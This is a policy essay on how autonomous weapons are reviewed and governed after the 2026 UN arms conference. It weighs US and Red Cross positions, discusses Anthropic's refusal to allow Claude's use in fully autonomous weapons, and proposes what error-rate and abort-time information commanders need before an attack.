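States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among the opponents. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers the technology.

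The parties gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and will decide only after the drafting whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency called this "a significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* comes from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a ban. Jurist describes the same 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one, which is a weaker commitment. Either way, national reviews will remain the main check on these weapons until at least the end of 2028. The drafting could still improve these reviews if the experts agreed on the minimum facts every review should contain, such as the tested conditions and the number of trials. States that disagree about a ban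 might accept such a minimum more easily.

### The dispute over sufficiency

American officials maintain that rigorous testing, together with training and limits on use, can provide enough confidence. The best argument for their view is that no army has ever had complete evidence about a weapon and that the law of war does not demand it. Attackers must take feasible precautions, so an autonomous munition should be compared with whatever the army would use instead. Suppose the alternative is 40 unguided shells, ten of which will land more than 100 metres from the target. A munition with a 5% chance of hitting the wrong vehicle could well endanger fewer people, and refusing to approve it would not protect anyone if the crew then fired the shells.

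This comparison requires an error rate that holds in the area of the attack. Gunners can predict fairly well how shells scatter because the same physics applies in every country. The munition's 5% error rate might turn out to be 1% in one valley and 30% in the next, where the enemy uses different camouflage. The American argument is therefore strong only within well-tested operating limits.

The Red Cross has argued since 2021 that states should prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It also wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and strict limits on the others. It reasons that commanders must judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive, and cannot do so if they cannot foresee what a weapon will strike or under what circumstances. Better average accuracy does not solve this,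 because the commander has to judge a particular attack.

The Red Cross's argument holds even though many lawful weapons are also unpredictable in this sense. Gunners do not know where a given shell will land, but they know the spread of possible landing points. With a recogniser in a new environment, the spread itself may be unknown. The argument's weakness is that "sufficiently" is no more exact in the Red Cross's proposed rule than in the American directive. A weapon that a strict American reviewer rejected for lack of evidence would probably also be banned under that rule, and a lenient government could call almost any weapon predictable. The larger practical difference is that a treaty could bind every party and rule out waivers, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own directive.

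Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a narrower argument in early 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for such weapons or for mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

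Anthropic knew its models' failures better than outside testers did, and it was arguing against a use of its own product. A general model also accepts an almost unlimited range of inputs and instructions, so it needs more testing than a recogniser trained on one type of vehicle. But a general statement about reliability cannot settle a particular case. A model might be too unreliable to search a city for targets but adequate for sorting pictures of an empty sea, and only tests of each use could show this. Anthropic's statement also concerned the models of early 2026. Newer models are considerably more capable, but that alone does not show that they fail rarely enough to be used in a weapon.

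The Pentagon also objected to a supplier deciding which lawful military operations its customer may carry out. That objection is reasonable, but a government with the authority to decide may still lack evidence that the models are reliable.

Delay also causes deaths. When Hegseth issued a directive in October 2026 to speed up defences against drones, a spokesperson for the responsible task force said that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*). Every extra month of trials makes soldiers and civilians under attack wait longer for defences, and no accident report will attribute their deaths to testing.

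Whether early use saves lives overall depends on the weapon, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a new interceptor would save three lives a week, so waiting ten weeks for trials would mean 30 more deaths. Without the trials, there is a 10% chance that the interceptor has a fault that will bring down a friendly aircraft with four people on board, an expected loss of 0.4 lives. Early use is clearly better on these figures. Now suppose the munition would save one life a week, or ten in all, but has a 25% chance of a fault that makes it attack a civilian vehicle on one launch in 50. If crews launched 1,000 munitions during the ten weeks, a faulty version would hit 20 civilian vehicles and, with four people killed in each, kill 80 people. Given the 25% chance of the fault, the expected loss would be 20 lives, twice the number saved.

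These figures are invented, and in practice officials could learn the chance and severity of a fault only from the trials they are thinking of skipping. The law also does not let an attacker offset civilian deaths in one place with lives saved in another. Still, the calculation shows why the argument that delay does harm is much stronger for interceptors than for weapons that search roads for targets. Operator-supervised interceptors are also already largely exempt from the senior reviews. For the munition, officials can reduce the harm from delay by first approving its use in a few tested conditions.

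### What a commander needs before an attack

Approval permits a commander to use the munition but does not make any particular attack lawful. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military objectives. They must also choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and refrain from attacking if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive, they must cancel or suspend the attack. The US Department of Defense's directive also requires American commanders to use autonomous weapons consistently with the weapons' design, testing, certification and approval.

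A commander cannot do this with a 400-page assurance case an hour before launch. Testers should reduce it to a page or two that covers at least the following:

| Information | Example for the munition | Decision it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Tested conditions | Desert, daylight, clear weather, no netting; surrender not tested | Whether to use it at all |
| Error rates by type of vehicle | Upper limits for crane lorries, buses and cars | Where to draw the search area |
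| Known failures | Often labels burnt-out guns as working ones | Whether to exclude old battlefields |
| Changes since testing | Same software; enemy decoys first seen last week | Whether the figures still apply |
| How to stop it | Abort takes about a second; does not work under jamming | How long the search may last |

An average error rate would hide much of what matters. Suppose the recogniser made no errors in trials with 150 different crane lorries, 3,000 buses and 30,000 cars. A summary could give the error rate as 0% for all three, but the 95% upper limits differ greatly because the numbers of vehicles do. If the commander's area contains 215 of these vehicles, the limits give the following cautious estimate of wrong "gun" labels should the munition look at all of them:

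| Vehicle | Number in the area | Upper limit on error rate | Wrong labels at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crane lorry | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| Bus | 5 | 0.1% | 0.005 |
| Car | 200 | 0.01% | 0.02 |

Crane lorries account for almost 90% of the 0.225 total, although they are fewer than 5% of the vehicles. If nine of the ten crane lorries are at one building site, excluding that site cuts the total to 0.045. The commander could make that change in a minute, but only with error rates by vehicle type and recent surveillance of the area. The two tables also don't show who is near the guns, and an attack on a correctly labelled target can still be unlawful if a bus has stopped beside it.

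Information about changes has to cover the enemy and the surroundings as well as the software. A digital fingerprint can show whether the software has changed, but only reports from the front can reveal new decoys or refugees on a road. If nobody has checked for such changes since the trials, the page should give the date of the last check, so that the commander does not assume that nothing has changed because no changes are listed.

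Approving officials and commanders need a realistic estimate of how long an operator has to abort an attack. Suppose a munition starts its dive 400 metres from the target and travels at 50 metres a second, so the dive lasts eight seconds. If the picture takes one second to reach the operator and the abort command takes 1.2 seconds to travel back and take effect, the operator has at most 5.8 seconds to notice a bus, understand the danger and press the button. Testers should measure how often real operators manage this when tired and watching several munitions. If they succeed only half the time, the commander should not rely on the abort as a safeguard.

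Under jamming, the commander can no longer cancel the attack after launch, so the precautions have to be complete beforehand. If the area was surveyed five minutes before launch and the weapon flies for ten minutes, the information may be 15 minutes old at the moment of attack. That is too old if buses pass the target every ten minutes. The commander could shorten the search, move the search area away from the road or choose a weapon whose operator can see the target.

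The page also needs testing. Patriot crews operated a system with known faults, and their training did not prepare them to question it. Testers could give commanders 20 planned missions in an exercise, eight of them outside the munition's operating limits, and count how many of the eight each commander refuses. If most commanders approve a mission in falling snow because they overlooked the weather entry, the testers should redesign the page and change the training before commanders use the page in war.
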